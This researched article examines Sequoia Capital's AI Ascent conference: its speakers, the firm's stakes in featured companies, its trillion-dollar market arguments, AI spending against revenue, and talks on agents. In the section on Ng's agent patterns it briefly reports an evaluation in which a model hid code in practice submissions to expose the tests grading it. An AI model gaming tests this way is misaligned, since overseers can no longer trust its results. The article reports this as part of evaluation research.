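# Sequoia Capital's AI Ascent conference: its talks, its market outlook and its predictions

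## What AI Ascent is and how its talks reach the public

AI Ascent is a one-day, invitation-only conference on artificial intelligence that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital has held in San Francisco every year since 2023. The guests are mostly founders of AI companies, researchers and technology executives. Sequoia later posts a selection of the talks on YouTube and some of them on its podcast.

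Don Valentine started Sequoia in 1972, and the firm was an early backer of Atari and Apple. Garfinkle (2025), in *Roelof Botha steps aside as Sequoia’s steward*, reported that it managed $56 billion. A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, such as university endowments, and uses it to buy shares in young private companies. Many of those companies fail. A few grow enough for the firm to sell its shares for many times what it paid, and it keeps part of that profit on top of a yearly management fee. Its income therefore depends on promising founders choosing it over rival firms, and on later buyers paying more for the shares than it did.

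Sequoia partners Pat Grady, Sonya Huang and Konstantine Buhler run the day and open it with a joint talk. In the 2024 talk, Sequoia Capital's *The AI opportunity*, Grady explained why AI matters as a business, Huang reviewed the state of the market, and Buhler looked further ahead. Grady has been at the firm since 2007 and is known for investing in software companies such as Snowflake and Zoom. Since November 2025 he has led Sequoia with Alfred Lin, who also interviews guests at the event.

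A few terms come up in nearly every talk. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that serves as the base for many products. The application layer is the companies that build products for end users on top of these models. In 2024, Sonya Huang described the market as a layer cake, with foundation models at the bottom, developer tools in the middle and applications on top. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and checking its own results.

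### The four editions

Details of the last three editions come from Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2024* (2024), *AI Ascent 2025* (2025) and *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). Details of the first come from *Sequoia Capital’s Mighty Struggle* (2023), a magazine story by Kate Clark and Abram Brown in The Information.

| Date | Guests | Some of the speakers and guests |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | about 100 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Kevin Scott (Microsoft) |
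| 20 March 2024 | 100 | Sam Altman, Daniela Amodei (Anthropic), Arthur Mensch (Mistral), Andrew Ng (AI Fund), Dylan Field (Figma), CJ Desai (ServiceNow), Andrej Karpathy (then an independent researcher) |
| 2 May 2025 | more than 100 | Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and Jim Fan (Nvidia), Jeff Dean (Google), Mike Krieger (Anthropic), Bret Taylor (Sierra) |
| 20 April 2026 | more than 150 | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Boris Cherny (Anthropic), Andrej Karpathy, Dmitri Dolgov (Waymo), Jim Fan |

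Sequoia published little of the 2023 event, so Clark and Brown's press report is an unusually important source. The guests met at Sequoia's offices in the Mission District. Roelof Botha, then head of the firm, hosted the event, and Sonya Huang, Buhler and Grady introduced the sessions. Lin held a question-and-answer session with Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in the morning and talked with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, in the afternoon. Between the long sessions, startups gave short demonstrations, including Scenario, which offers generative AI to game developers. Its chief executive, Emmanuel de Maistre, was struck by the energy and optimism at the event. The guests also included Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Amodei, whose two-year-old company, Anthropic, was valued at $4.1 billion.

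Clark and Brown called the day "a show of force", and Sequoia had reason to want one. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed four months earlier, and *Sequoia's Bad Year Just Got Much Worse* (Newcomer, 2022) reported that the firm's $210 million stake looked worthless. Sequoia had also put $800 million into Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, which had lost at least half its value by May 2023, according to The Information's *Taking Stock of Sequoia’s Miserable Year* (2023).

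One prediction from that first event is on record because Buhler repeated it on stage a year later. He recalled Jensen Huang saying that in the future computers would generate pixels instead of rendering them. In rendering, the older method, a program starts with an exact description of the scene and calculates the color of each pixel by fixed rules. A generative model learns what things look like from many images and produces a new picture to fit a request.

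Buhler used the letter A to explain the difference. Computers have traditionally stored the letter as a grid of dots, each present or absent. A model represents the idea of an A as a point in a space with many dimensions, and from that point it can draw the letter in any typeface. Buhler expected computers to go on to use context as well, reading the word "multidimensional" for its meaning in a sentence and ignoring the A inside it. Jensen Huang's prediction, as Buhler told it, included no date and no measure of how much of what people see on screens it covered, so it is hard to judge right or wrong.

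The later editions are better documented, and the partners' tone grew more urgent over time. In 2024 they said the promised productivity gains were starting to become clear. In 2025 Grady told founders to "go at maximum velocity, all of the time". In 2026 he advised them to exploit the gap between what the models could already do and what the largest companies had put to use.

### The essays behind the event

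Sequoia partners Sonya Huang and Grady set out their view of the market before the first conference, in *Generative AI: A Creative New World*. They published it in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and credited OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a co-writer. They distinguished older, analytical AI, which finds patterns in data to detect fraud or estimate delivery times, from generative AI, which writes, draws and codes. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown about a millionfold between 2015 and 2020. They expected a wave of new applications like the one that followed the iPhone, because costs were falling and access was opening up, but conceded that the first of these applications were "somewhat gimmicky and thin".

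They also thought the companies that would last were those that started early on a cycle that made them hard to catch. In this cycle, a product with many users collects data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users.

A chart in the essay gave expected dates for progress in each medium, and Sonya Huang and Grady called everything from 2025 onward "just a guess". The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022) summarized the chart's forecast for 2030 as generative AI largely replacing or comprehensively complementing human labor in code, language and images. Speech, video and 3D models were at an earlier stage.

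Within a year, Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act Two* (2023) acknowledged that the guess had been too slow. Sequoia had expected to wait nearly a decade for intern-level code, Hollywood-quality video and speech that did not sound mechanical. The paper said that this future had already arrived, citing synthetic voices from ElevenLabs and a festival of AI films run by Runway. The voices were good evidence, and ElevenLabs had more than $400 million in revenue by the spring of 2026. A film festival is much weaker evidence of Hollywood quality.

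By 2025, AI had advanced fastest in coding. At that year's conference, Sonya Huang said coding had reached "screaming product-market fit", meaning that customers clearly wanted the AI coding tools on sale. Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said at the 2026 event that he had not written a line of code himself that year. He and Sequoia both benefit from such statements, but the products described are far beyond an intern's level, years ahead of the original schedule. In January 2026, Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* (2026) told founders that their dreams for 2030 had become possible that year.

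Sonya Huang and Grady listed four more mistakes in 2023. They had not foreseen that demand would exceed the supply of Nvidia's chips, so that many companies were limited by access to chips rather than by a lack of customers. They had expected different companies to make models and applications, but the most successful early products came from companies that did both. They had not thought that established firms such as Google and Adobe could respond as fast as they did. The data flywheel also protected startups less than Huang and Grady had hoped, because the next foundation model might erase any advantage a startup gained from its own data. They now put more trust in products that customers had built into their daily work.

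The essay's mistaken predictions are more informative than its correct ones because they were specific enough to be proved wrong. The list of correct predictions opens with "Generative AI is a thing" and includes the arguments over copyright and ethics. The essay also reports low daily use, which few investors in the field would have been eager to publish. Only 14% of the typical generative AI app's monthly users opened it on a given day, compared with 60 to 65% for some of the best consumer products.

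At the 2024 conference, Sonya Huang returned to the question of where the value would settle. She said that a year earlier the partners had expected an explosion of new companies in the application layer. Investors had instead poured money into foundation models, and Huang said the application layer felt as if it was "just getting going".

### How the public record is made

Sequoia makes most of the choices that determine what the public sees of AI Ascent. It draws up the guest list and selects which recorded sessions to feature. According to its pages for 2024 and 2025, some sessions in both years were off the record. The 2026 page doesn't mention any off-the-record sessions and refers readers to a YouTube playlist for the "full lineup". People who weren't in the room cannot tell how frank or interesting the off-the-record sessions were.

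Sequoia's partners also ask the questions. The firm released a series of talks from the 2026 event on its podcast, *Training Data*, between 30 April and 8 May. Buhler interviewed Hassabis and Dolgov, Lin interviewed Brockman, and two other partners, Lauren Reeder and Andrew Reed, interviewed Cherny and the head of ElevenLabs. The podcast carries a notice that its content is not investment advice. These are friendly conversations between an investor and people whose companies it has invested in or might like to invest in. Nearly all the speakers on Sequoia's lists build, sell or fund AI, and the lists include no regulators, labor economists or prominent critics of the industry.

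The talks reach a far larger audience online than in the room. Sequoia uploaded the 2025 opening talk, *AI's Trillion-Dollar Opportunity* (2025), five days after the event, and it had about 451,000 views by June 2026. The recordings also let anyone check exactly what the speakers said and when, even if the speakers later change their minds.

### What Sequoia owns

Sequoia has invested in several of the companies that appear at AI Ascent. It first backed OpenAI in 2021 and has joined several of its funding rounds since, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). An OpenAI leader has appeared at every edition of the conference. Sequoia also holds a stake in Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms, and Garfinkle names Grady as the partner behind the investment. Sonya Huang and Grady presented Harvey as a model company in their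 2023 essay, and Huang cited it again in the 2024 opening talk as proof that AI was taking over legal work. Neither the essay nor the talk mentioned a Sequoia investment alongside the praise.

Anthropic's people, by contrast, spoke at or attended AI Ascent for years before Sequoia invested in the company. The Decoder's *New Sequoia leadership greenlights first Anthropic investment* (2026) reported that Botha had avoided Anthropic and warned against concentrating venture money in a handful of highly valued startups. Grady and Lin replaced him in November 2025. Botha presented the change as a planned handover, but The Decoder wrote that the firm had ousted him. News of Sequoia's first Anthropic investment came two months after the change in leadership.

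The April 2026 conference was the first under leaders who had committed the firm more heavily to the largest AI companies. Four days earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Sequoia’s New Leaders Raise About $7 Billion for Biggest Bets* (2026) reported that a new fund would let Sequoia invest more in companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Less than six weeks after the conference, Anthropic (2026) named Sequoia as one of four investors leading a $65 billion funding round at a $965 billion valuation. After raising the new fund, Sequoia also committed $10 billion to AI and to the factories, power plants and machines that AI might run, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and ‘reindustrialization’* (2026). The conference talks had covered robotics, among other subjects.

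The partners profit if people believe them, because enthusiasm among other investors raises the price of shares Sequoia already holds, and founders who think the firm understands AI are more likely to take its money. Competition for these founders is intense. The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* (2026) described how Sequoia pursued the chip startup Etched, which it had turned down in 2023. Partners flew with one of the founders, hosted him at a home in Los Angeles and sent a delegation to inspect the chip designs. AI Ascent gives the firm a day with more than a hundred founders. In 2024 Grady told them that many of the next companies to reach a billion dollars in revenue were probably in the room.

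The partners do, however, have information that most commentators lack. Startups seeking investment from Sequoia show it their revenue and customer retention, and its portfolio companies keep reporting to it. Some of what the partners said on stage also ran against their interest, and those remarks deserve more trust than forecasts that favor the firm's own investments. Sonya Huang, for example, told the 2024 audience that people still treated AI apps as something to tinker with once a week or once a month, and that the industry was spending far more on chips than it earned.

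Sequoia also loses money when it is wrong, as it did on FTX. That risk disciplines its investments but only loosely its speeches, so it helps to compare the two. At a Goldman Sachs event in September 2024, Grady said that most billion-dollar AI companies would come from applications rather than models. Bloomberg Law's *Sequoia Sees Bigger Money in AI-Linked Software Than Models* (2024) reported that the firm had by then invested about $150 million in companies building foundation models. Grady's prediction was about the number of companies rather than dollars, and it may yet prove right. But twenty months later, his firm was helping to lead a $65 billion round for a company that builds models.

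## How the partners argue that the AI market is worth trillions

In his opening talk at the 2024 conference, Grady compared AI to cloud software, which customers use over the internet and usually pay for by subscription. He called the analogy "imperfect for a million reasons, but still useful". He put the total addressable market for software, meaning the yearly revenue a seller would earn if it won every possible customer, at about $350 billion in 2010, including $6 billion for cloud software. By 2023, the total had grown to $650 billion and cloud software to $400 billion.

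Grady described this as growth of 40% a year over 15 years, but going from his figure of $6 billion to his figure of $400 billion takes about 32% a year over 15 years, or 38% over the 13 years between his two dates. At 40% a year for 15 years, cloud software would have passed $900 billion, more than his figure for all software.

The slip barely weakens the analogy. A bigger limitation is that the software market as a whole grew only about 5% a year. The market for older kinds of software shrank from $344 billion to $250 billion as customers moved to the cloud, so part of cloud's growth came from existing spending. The history is good evidence that a new kind of software can take over a market quickly, but weaker evidence that the market will become many times larger.

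Grady argued that that growth could come from services. The cloud had replaced software with software, he said, but AI could replace services because it can create, reason and deal with people in a human-like way. He therefore put the starting market at "possibly tens of trillions" of dollars, without giving a breakdown. The world economy produced a little over $100 trillion in 2023, and services made up well over half of it, so an estimate in the tens of trillions must include a large share of all the services people pay for. Those services include nursing, bus driving and rented housing, which software can assist but mostly cannot supply. Grady did say that everything in the talk was a hypothesis.

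He also argued that the timing was right because each wave of computing had added to the ones before: silicon chips in the 1960s, then computer systems built from them, networked PCs, the internet, the cloud and smartphones. The idea of AI dated back to the 1940s, but only now were computing power, fast networks and online data all cheap and plentiful. Grady expected 40 or 50 AI companies to pass $1 billion in yearly revenue within 10 to 15 years.

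### From selling tools to selling work

At the 2025 conference, Grady gave a lower floor for the market. *Nature doesn't like vacuum*, in the newsletter ProductGeeks, summarized his claim as that the AI market is starting out at least ten times as large as the software market was when the cloud transition began. On his 2024 figures, that is at least $3.5 trillion. Sequoia's description of the video, which CourseChunks copied, calls AI "at least 10x larger than cloud computing", which is about $4 trillion if the comparison is with cloud revenue in 2023. *Key Takeaways from Sequoia AI Ascent 2025*, by Fighter's World, puts the cloud market itself at $4 trillion. That is probably a mistake, since it is ten times Grady's earlier figure and far more than he said the world spent on all software.

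Grady explained how a company could reach this larger market in stages. An accounting startup, for example, might first sell a bookkeeping program, then a copilot that suggests entries for an accountant to approve, and finally an autopilot that delivers finished accounts. At the last stage, the startup is selling work. It charges for a completed task, as an accounting firm does, and the customer pays from its labor budget, which is usually far larger than its software budget.

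A year earlier, at another conference, Grady had told founders to "find the services industry and AI-enable it", according to Newcomer's *Lessons from Past Technology Waves* (2024). Sequoia partner Julien Bek later named the services he had in mind, which included insurance brokerage and claims, payroll, accounting and audits, tax advice, IT support and simple legal work, Fortune (2026) reported. He chose services that customers already outsource and that require a lot of intelligence but only some judgment. He also said critics had misunderstood the word "autopilot". A human pilot still monitors the aircraft and handles the hardest parts, and Bek expected people to do the same in these businesses.

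This market is more believable than a general services market of tens of trillions of dollars, because each item on the list has existing customers and a known price. But if people still have to supervise the work, some of the labor budget will keep going to them.

In the 2025 talk, the partners also gave reasons why adoption might be faster this time. About 5.6 billion people were online, compared with 200 million in the early days of the cloud, and news of a product could spread on Reddit and X within hours. These conditions help a free chatbot more than they help a product that must pass a hospital's security review.

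### Buhler's $10 trillion

In an August 2025 talk outside the conference, Buhler spoke of "a 10 to the 13th $10 trillion opportunity", according to Glasp, a site that collects video transcripts. Fighter's World reports that Grady gave the same figure in a May talk as the size of the US market for software and services. If Buhler meant the same thing, the $10 trillion is what customers now spend on work that AI might do, and AI companies would earn only part of it.

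The argument in *The $10 Trillion AI Revolution*, Sequoia Capital's page for the talk, is mostly about speed. The first steam engine appeared in 1712, the first factory system 67 years later, and the perfected assembly line 144 years after that, in 1923. For AI, Sequoia starts in 1999 with the first graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that now runs most AI. It dates the first "AI factory" to 2016, only 17 years later, and expects the "cognitive assembly line" in the 2020s.

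Buhler argues that complex systems need specialized parts as well as general-purpose ones once they pass a certain size. Startups would supply the specialized parts for each industry, and their founders could become the Rockefellers and Carnegies of AI.

The dates are too flexible to support a forecast. Ford had a moving assembly line in 1913, ten years before the date on Sequoia's page, and the 1999 GPU was made for video games. Even a correct timeline would only show how soon AI might spread through the economy, not how much money its sellers would make.

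### Revenue against spending

The partners themselves raised the most obvious objection, that spending on AI chips far exceeded generative AI revenue. "The math isn't mathing yet," Sonya Huang told the audience in 2024. She said generative AI was earning about $3 billion a year, excluding what the largest technology companies and cloud providers made from it. Subscription software had taken nearly a decade to reach that level. But customers had spent about $50 billion on Nvidia's chips in the previous year alone, or roughly $17 for every dollar of generative AI revenue.

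Her estimate of chip spending was sound, since Nvidia's data center hardware brought in $47.5 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware. She also said AI apps kept far fewer of their users after a month than popular mobile apps did. People told Sequoia that they gave up on the apps because an impressive demonstration had led them to expect too much.

Huang credited the question about spending to David Cahn, another Sequoia partner. In Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $200B Question*, from September 2023, he worked out how much revenue would justify the chips that companies were buying:

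1. Nvidia was on course to sell $50 billion of GPUs a year.
2. Running them in a data center would cost about as much again, which brought the total to $100 billion.
3. The companies using the chips needed a profit too. At a gross margin of 50%, meaning that half of revenue is left after direct costs, they would have to earn $200 billion.

Cahn assumed the industry had $75 billion of revenue, far more than Huang counted six months later, and still found a gap of $125 billion. He repeated the calculation in June 2024 in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*. Nvidia's expected sales had tripled to about $150 billion a year, and he doubled that figure twice to get $600 billion.

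The result is the revenue that one year's chip purchases must bring in over the several years the chips work. It becomes a yearly target only if companies keep buying chips at the same rate. Cahn also assumes a 50% margin, and a company that accepted a lower one would need less revenue.

By 2026 both AI revenue and capital spending had grown enormously. Benjamin Todd, a writer who tracks AI forecasts, found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July. Annualized revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion,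 for a total of as much as $740 billion.

| | Spending counted | Revenue counted | Spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from Huang's talk | $50 billion, Nvidia chips only | $3 billion, generative AI without the largest technology companies | about $17 |
| 2026 | up to $740 billion, all capital spending by four companies | $100 billion annualized, OpenAI and Anthropic only | about $7.40 |

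The two ratios measure different things. The later one includes buildings, power equipment and even Amazon's warehouses, but covers only four buyers. Its revenue figure covers only two AI companies and annualizes their revenue from a month or quarter of fast growth. Neither row includes the extra advertising revenue that Meta and Google earn by using AI.

Even so, revenue has probably grown faster than spending. Adding data center costs to the 2023 figure, as Cahn did, would raise it to about $33 of spending per dollar of revenue, making the improvement larger. But the gap between spending and revenue has grown from $47 billion to as much as $640 billion. Capital spending already includes buildings, so only Cahn's second doubling applies to the 2026 plans. If all of that spending were for AI, it would have to bring in about $1.5 trillion over its lifetime.

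Cahn has kept returning to the question, including on the Big Technology Podcast, where he discussed a "trillion-dollar payback" and the danger that the revenue will arrive later than investors need it. Vlad Barbalat made a similar point on a panel in May 2026, recorded in the Milken Institute's *The Productivity Shock* (2026). He said that people looking back at railroads, electricity and the internet rarely conclude that society built too little, but that the benefits can come late, in which case the investors who paid for the building lose money.

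Some investors became more worried about this in the autumn. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026. Reuters listed doubts about financing and returns on AI spending among the causes. A fall in share prices reflects a change in investors' expectations, and customers could keep buying AI products even as prices fell.

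### Who would keep the money

The partners expect most of the value to go to the application layer. Grady's evidence in 2025 was that most companies that reached $1 billion in revenue in earlier transitions sold applications. The early AI successes he cited included ChatGPT, Harvey, the coding tool Cursor and Sierra, which builds customer service agents.

ChatGPT is an awkward example for a founder without a foundation model, because OpenAI makes both the application and its underlying model. Grady acknowledged that model companies were moving into applications, and the 2026 revenue figures suggest he was right to worry. Customers may be spending mostly on applications, but much of the money goes to companies that also own the models.

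Sequoia's partners differ on what protects an AI company from competitors. In June, TBPN Digest (2025) summarized Cahn's view that nobody can keep research ideas to themselves for long, so the amount of computing power a company controls may be the only lasting advantage. Few startups could compete on those terms. Grady told founders to start from a customer's problem, specialize in one industry and solve the problem end to end. He also advised them to collect data from the product's use, provided the data measurably improved the business.

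He also warned them about "vibe revenue", which comes from customers who are only trying a product out. According to cnyes, a Taiwanese financial news site, he complained that many teams chased this money without asking whether users had changed their habits. Founders could find out by checking how many people used the product, how often, and whether they stayed.

Sonya Huang reported a better result on that test than the year before. The share of ChatGPT's monthly users who opened it on a given day had caught up with Reddit's, according to both Fighter's World and Coconote's *AI Market and Future Outlook* (2025), a set of notes made from the recording. This is good evidence that people had made a daily habit of ChatGPT, but it covers only one product, and Sequoia owns shares in the company that makes it. The 14% in Sequoia's 2023 essay was for the typical AI app, so comparing it with ChatGPT's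 figure doesn't show how much apps in general had improved.

By 2026 Grady had condensed the advice to founders into the acronym MAD, for moats, affordance and diffusion gap. A moat is an advantage that competitors find hard to copy. In *Sequoia's 'This is AGI' talk, distilled*, Hunter G explained that customers change more slowly than models, so a close fit with a customer's needs should outlast any technical feature.

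Designers use "affordance" to mean how clearly a product shows people what to do with it. Claude Code was powerful, but its users typed commands into a bare text window, which would confuse many office workers, so a startup could build an easier way to do one particular job. Grady used "diffusion gap" to mean large companies' delay in putting the models to use, and he saw it widening every day.

The diffusion gap is also a reason to doubt that the AI market will reach trillions of dollars as soon as the partners expect. A large company that takes years to adopt AI gives startups time to win its business, but it pays nobody for AI in the meantime, while the data centers have already cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Model companies can also make their own products easier to use, which would take away the startups' opportunity.

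### If the work becomes much cheaper

The main weakness in the argument is that the partners also expect AI to lower prices. In 2024 Buhler called AI above all a productivity revolution and showed that large US companies needed ever fewer workers for each $1 million of revenue. He hoped AI would lower the cost of education and medical care, which had risen much faster than inflation. In 2026 the partners compared intelligence to aluminum, which was once precious enough for Tiffany's to display. Electrolysis, which extracts the metal with electricity, then made it cheap enough to throw away.

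Today's spending on services is a poor guide to future revenue if AI makes those services much cheaper. If AI cuts the price of a task by 90% and customers buy the same number of tasks, a $10 trillion market shrinks to $1 trillion. If they buy three times as many, it shrinks to $3 trillion, and they would have to buy ten times as many to keep it at $10 trillion. Society could gain a great deal from the cheaper work, but most of the gain would go to customers.

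Bret Taylor, who runs Sierra and chairs OpenAI, proposed a price cut of about 90% at the 2025 conference, saying it was easy to sell something valuable "for an order of magnitude less money than the current cost". In the same talk, published as Sequoia Capital's *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models ft. Bret Taylor of Sierra*, he also gave the fullest answer to the objection that lower prices would shrink the market. He argued that cheaper models increase demand because people find new uses for them, and that most companies would put what they save into growth.

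The AI market itself offers evidence for this. Fighter's World reported from the 2025 talk that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, had dropped 99% in a year and a half, yet spending rose. An investor's analysis published by Interactive Brokers put OpenAI's annualized revenue at roughly $20 billion and Anthropic's at $9 billion, after two years of very rapid growth. Their combined revenue has since more than tripled. Aluminum fits the pattern too. Smelters now produce about 70 million tonnes a year, an amount nobody would have bought at the old price.

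Lower prices will raise demand for some services more than others. A company that can get software written for a tenth of the price may well order ten times as much, because most companies have a long list of programs they want. But it needs only one set of audited accounts a year, however cheap the audit is, and the amount of payroll work depends on how many people it employs. Several of the services Bek recommended are like audits and payroll in this respect. They are attractive to a startup taking business from existing firms, but their total revenue may end up much lower than it is now.

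How long prices stay high depends partly on how companies charge. Under Sierra's outcome-based pricing, customers pay a pre-agreed fee for each problem the agent solves by itself, and nothing if it has to pass the problem to a person. Taylor compared this to a sales commission. He said that selling extra productivity to lawyers is a fairly small market, but a finished antitrust review is worth what a client would otherwise pay expensive people to do it. He expected this difference to produce the first trillion-dollar company selling business applications. At the time, the largest specialists in such applications were worth $200 billion to $300 billion.

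Outcome pricing also gives startups an advantage over established software firms, which would have to give up dependable subscription income to copy it. But it doesn't suit every buyer. Taylor told a story, which he wasn't sure was true, that LinkedIn had to switch its recruiting product from usage fees to subscriptions because personnel departments couldn't get approval for a bill that changed every month. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, charges for some AI by the number of users, some by the agent and some by the amount of use, according to Sequoia Capital's *Workday CEO Carl Eschenbach*.

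Grady expected AI companies' profit margins to improve as their computing costs fell and they charged more for finished work. Taylor was less optimistic about charging more, and called the sales pitch based on cost savings "a temporary drug". He said customers now compare an agent's price with the wages of the people who would otherwise do the job, but in ten years they will compare it with the price of other agents.

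## How the conference explains agents, and whether they arrived on time

Charging for finished work makes sense only if AI can finish it. At the 2024 conference, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who runs the startup builder AI Fund, explained how agents might do so. He compared the usual way of using a language model to typing an essay from start to finish without pressing backspace. An agent can instead write an outline, look things up, write a draft and revise it. In the talk, released as Sequoia Capital's *What's next for AI agentic workflows ft. Andrew Ng of AI Fund* (2024), Ng suggested that this way of working might advance AI more than the next generation of models would.

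### Ng's four patterns

That same month, *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1* (Ng, 2024) sorted the methods into four patterns: reflection, tool use, planning and collaboration between several agents. A small programming job can use all of them. Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that adds up sales by month. The model first plans the steps: read the sales file, group the entries by date and add up each group. It writes the program, then uses a tool to run it on a few sales whose totals the owner has already worked out. One test fails because the program read 3/4 as March 4, but the shop meant April 3.

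In the reflection step, the surrounding software sends the model its own code and the failed test, prompts it to identify the error, and then prompts it to write a corrected version. A second agent, often the same model with a different prompt, can do the criticizing. Ng wrote in his newsletter, The Batch (2024), that he found this split between a writer and a critic convenient. The improvement comes from prompting an unchanged model several times and checking its answers.

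For evidence, Ng's team compared several research groups' results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems graded automatically by running tests on the submitted code. GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems in one attempt, and the newer GPT-4 solved 67.0%. Inside an agent loop, GPT-3.5 solved up to 95.1%. Switching to GPT-4 removed about a third of GPT-3.5's failures, and the best agent loop removed about nine-tenths.

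The 95.1% is the best result among several methods, and the loops used more computation than a single attempt. Ng thought the extra computation was worthwhile because many fast tokens from a slightly weaker model could beat fewer, slower tokens from a better one, according to Video Highlight's outline of the talk, *What's next for AI agentic workflows ft. Andrew Ng of AI Fund*. A more serious limit is that HumanEval problems are short, clearly specified and easy to check, whereas few office tasks have a known correct answer to check against.

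Ng was right about the method. By 2026, The Batch was describing coding loops in which an agent keeps working until it meets a condition, such as a product specification. But an agent can meet the condition without doing the job. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid code in its practice submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its grade.

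### Karpathy's operating system

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had just left the company, closed the 2024 event by describing what he thought every AI lab was building. In Sequoia Capital's *Making AI accessible with Andrej Karpathy and Stephanie Zhan*, he called it an "LLM OS", an operating system built around a large language model. The model is the central processor, and text, images and audio are the peripherals, like a computer's keyboard, screen and microphone. The system also connects to all the ordinary software people have already written. Users give it high-level tasks, and it starts agents to carry them out.

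Karpathy used the comparison to answer founders who feared that OpenAI would crush them. Windows comes with a browser, but people can install a different one. OpenAI would likewise supply a few default apps and leave room for specialized ones. He also expected the market to resemble the one for operating systems, with a few proprietary products like Windows and macOS alongside a large family of open ones like Linux.

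He put models such as Llama and Mistral in between. Their makers release the finished model without the data and code used to train it, which he likened to handing out a program without its source code. A startup can adapt such a model to its own work, but the more it does so, the worse the model gets at everything else. To prevent that, the startup would need the original training data.

The analogy explains the parts of an agent well, but it makes agents sound more dependable than they are. Unlike a processor, a language model may produce different results from the same instructions. Karpathy acknowledged this, calling agents "quite autonomous, but not fully autonomous" and saying people still had to work out how to supervise them. That morning at the conference, Sonya Huang had predicted that 2024 would bring agents able to "take the human out of the loop entirely".

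### Buhler's agent economy

Buhler was already interested in groups of agents in 2024. He compared them to a combine harvester, in which thousands of mechanical systems work together to do what a farmer once did with a sickle. He said he put his own questions to GPT-4, Mistral Large and Claude 3 at once and had them work both with and against each other.

In 2025 he extended the idea to an "agent economy". According to *The Speech That Redefined AI's Economic Future* (2025), he defined it as one in which agents also "transfer resources, make transactions, keep track of each other" and judge who is reliable. According to Fighter's World, he thought it needed persistent identity, communication protocols, and security and trust.

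Buhler used "persistent identity" to mean that an agent should keep a stable character and remember the people it works for. Developers could already store old conversations and retrieve the relevant parts, or give a model a very long text to read, but he considered these partial solutions. By late 2026 the leading chatbots had memory features that carried facts about a user from one conversation to the next. Outsiders still had no dependable way to tell whose agent they were dealing with. Participants at a workshop on agents and the internet, described in IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, warned of a "traceability crisis", because today's login and record-keeping systems assume that an identifiable person is behind every action.

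Buhler compared the second requirement to TCP/IP, the shared rules that let any computer on the internet exchange data with any other. Two candidates already existed when he spoke. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives models a standard way to reach tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) helps agents find and message each other. Both were gaining users, according to Devconnect's *The Trust Layer in the Agentic Stack* (2026). Neither protocol verifies that the agent at the other end is honest. Catena Labs' *How AI Uses Money* warned that agent commerce could split into incompatible systems, though Catena sells financial services for agents and would benefit from common standards.

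Payments moved fastest. Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe and Google all launched agent payment systems between April and September 2025, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. The foundation said agents still lacked a single credential that would prove their identity and authority to pay at any shop. It also cited a consumer survey in which 61% would trust an agent with a purchase under $20, but only 39% with a larger one.

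Trust is the least developed of the three. Developers have proposed ERC-8004, a standard on the Ethereum blockchain that combines a register of agents with a record of their reputations. Devconnect's panel said more than 100 projects were involved. A reputation system helps a buyer choose between agents, but it cannot guarantee that the agents will follow their instructions. METR has already investigated how agents behaved and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

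Buhler also expected companies to need far fewer people. Fighter's World gives the example of a "one-person unicorn", a startup worth at least $1 billion with a single worker. Buhler warned that getting more done with fewer people would mean less certainty, because managers would have to get used to software that doesn't always give the same answer, according to Coconote.

In a well-known 2025 case, Maor Shlomo sold Base44, which builds apps from written descriptions, to the website company Wix for about $80 million, roughly six months after starting it. He was its only owner, but it had eight employees by then, and the price was less than a tenth of the $1 billion that makes a startup a unicorn. The sale is good evidence that a tiny team can build something valuable quickly, but weaker evidence for a company of one, because customers, security and payments all create work that somebody has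 to take responsibility for.

### "This is AGI"

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In January 2026, Grady and Sonya Huang declared in their essay *2026: This is AGI* that AGI had arrived. They defined it as "the ability to figure things out".

They said it required three ingredients. The first was pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, and it supplied the knowledge behind ChatGPT in 2022. The second was inference-time compute, the extra computation a model uses while working on an answer, which made reasoning possible in OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Huang had correctly predicted at the 2024 conference that progress of this kind would come within a year. The third was iteration, the ability to try something, notice a mistake and try again. Grady and Huang thought Claude Code and other coding agents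 had become capable of this only in the previous few weeks.

At the April conference, Huang described the same development as models, tools and harnesses coming together. The harness is the software around the model. It runs the loop, passes requests to tools, and saves notes so the agent can continue when it has more material than the model can take in at once. Under the division of labor in the January essay, AI labs train models to stay on track for longer, and application companies build harnesses. That leaves plenty for Sequoia's startups to do, but the division is already breaking down, since Anthropic makes both Claude Code, one of the three harnesses Grady and Huang praised, and its model.

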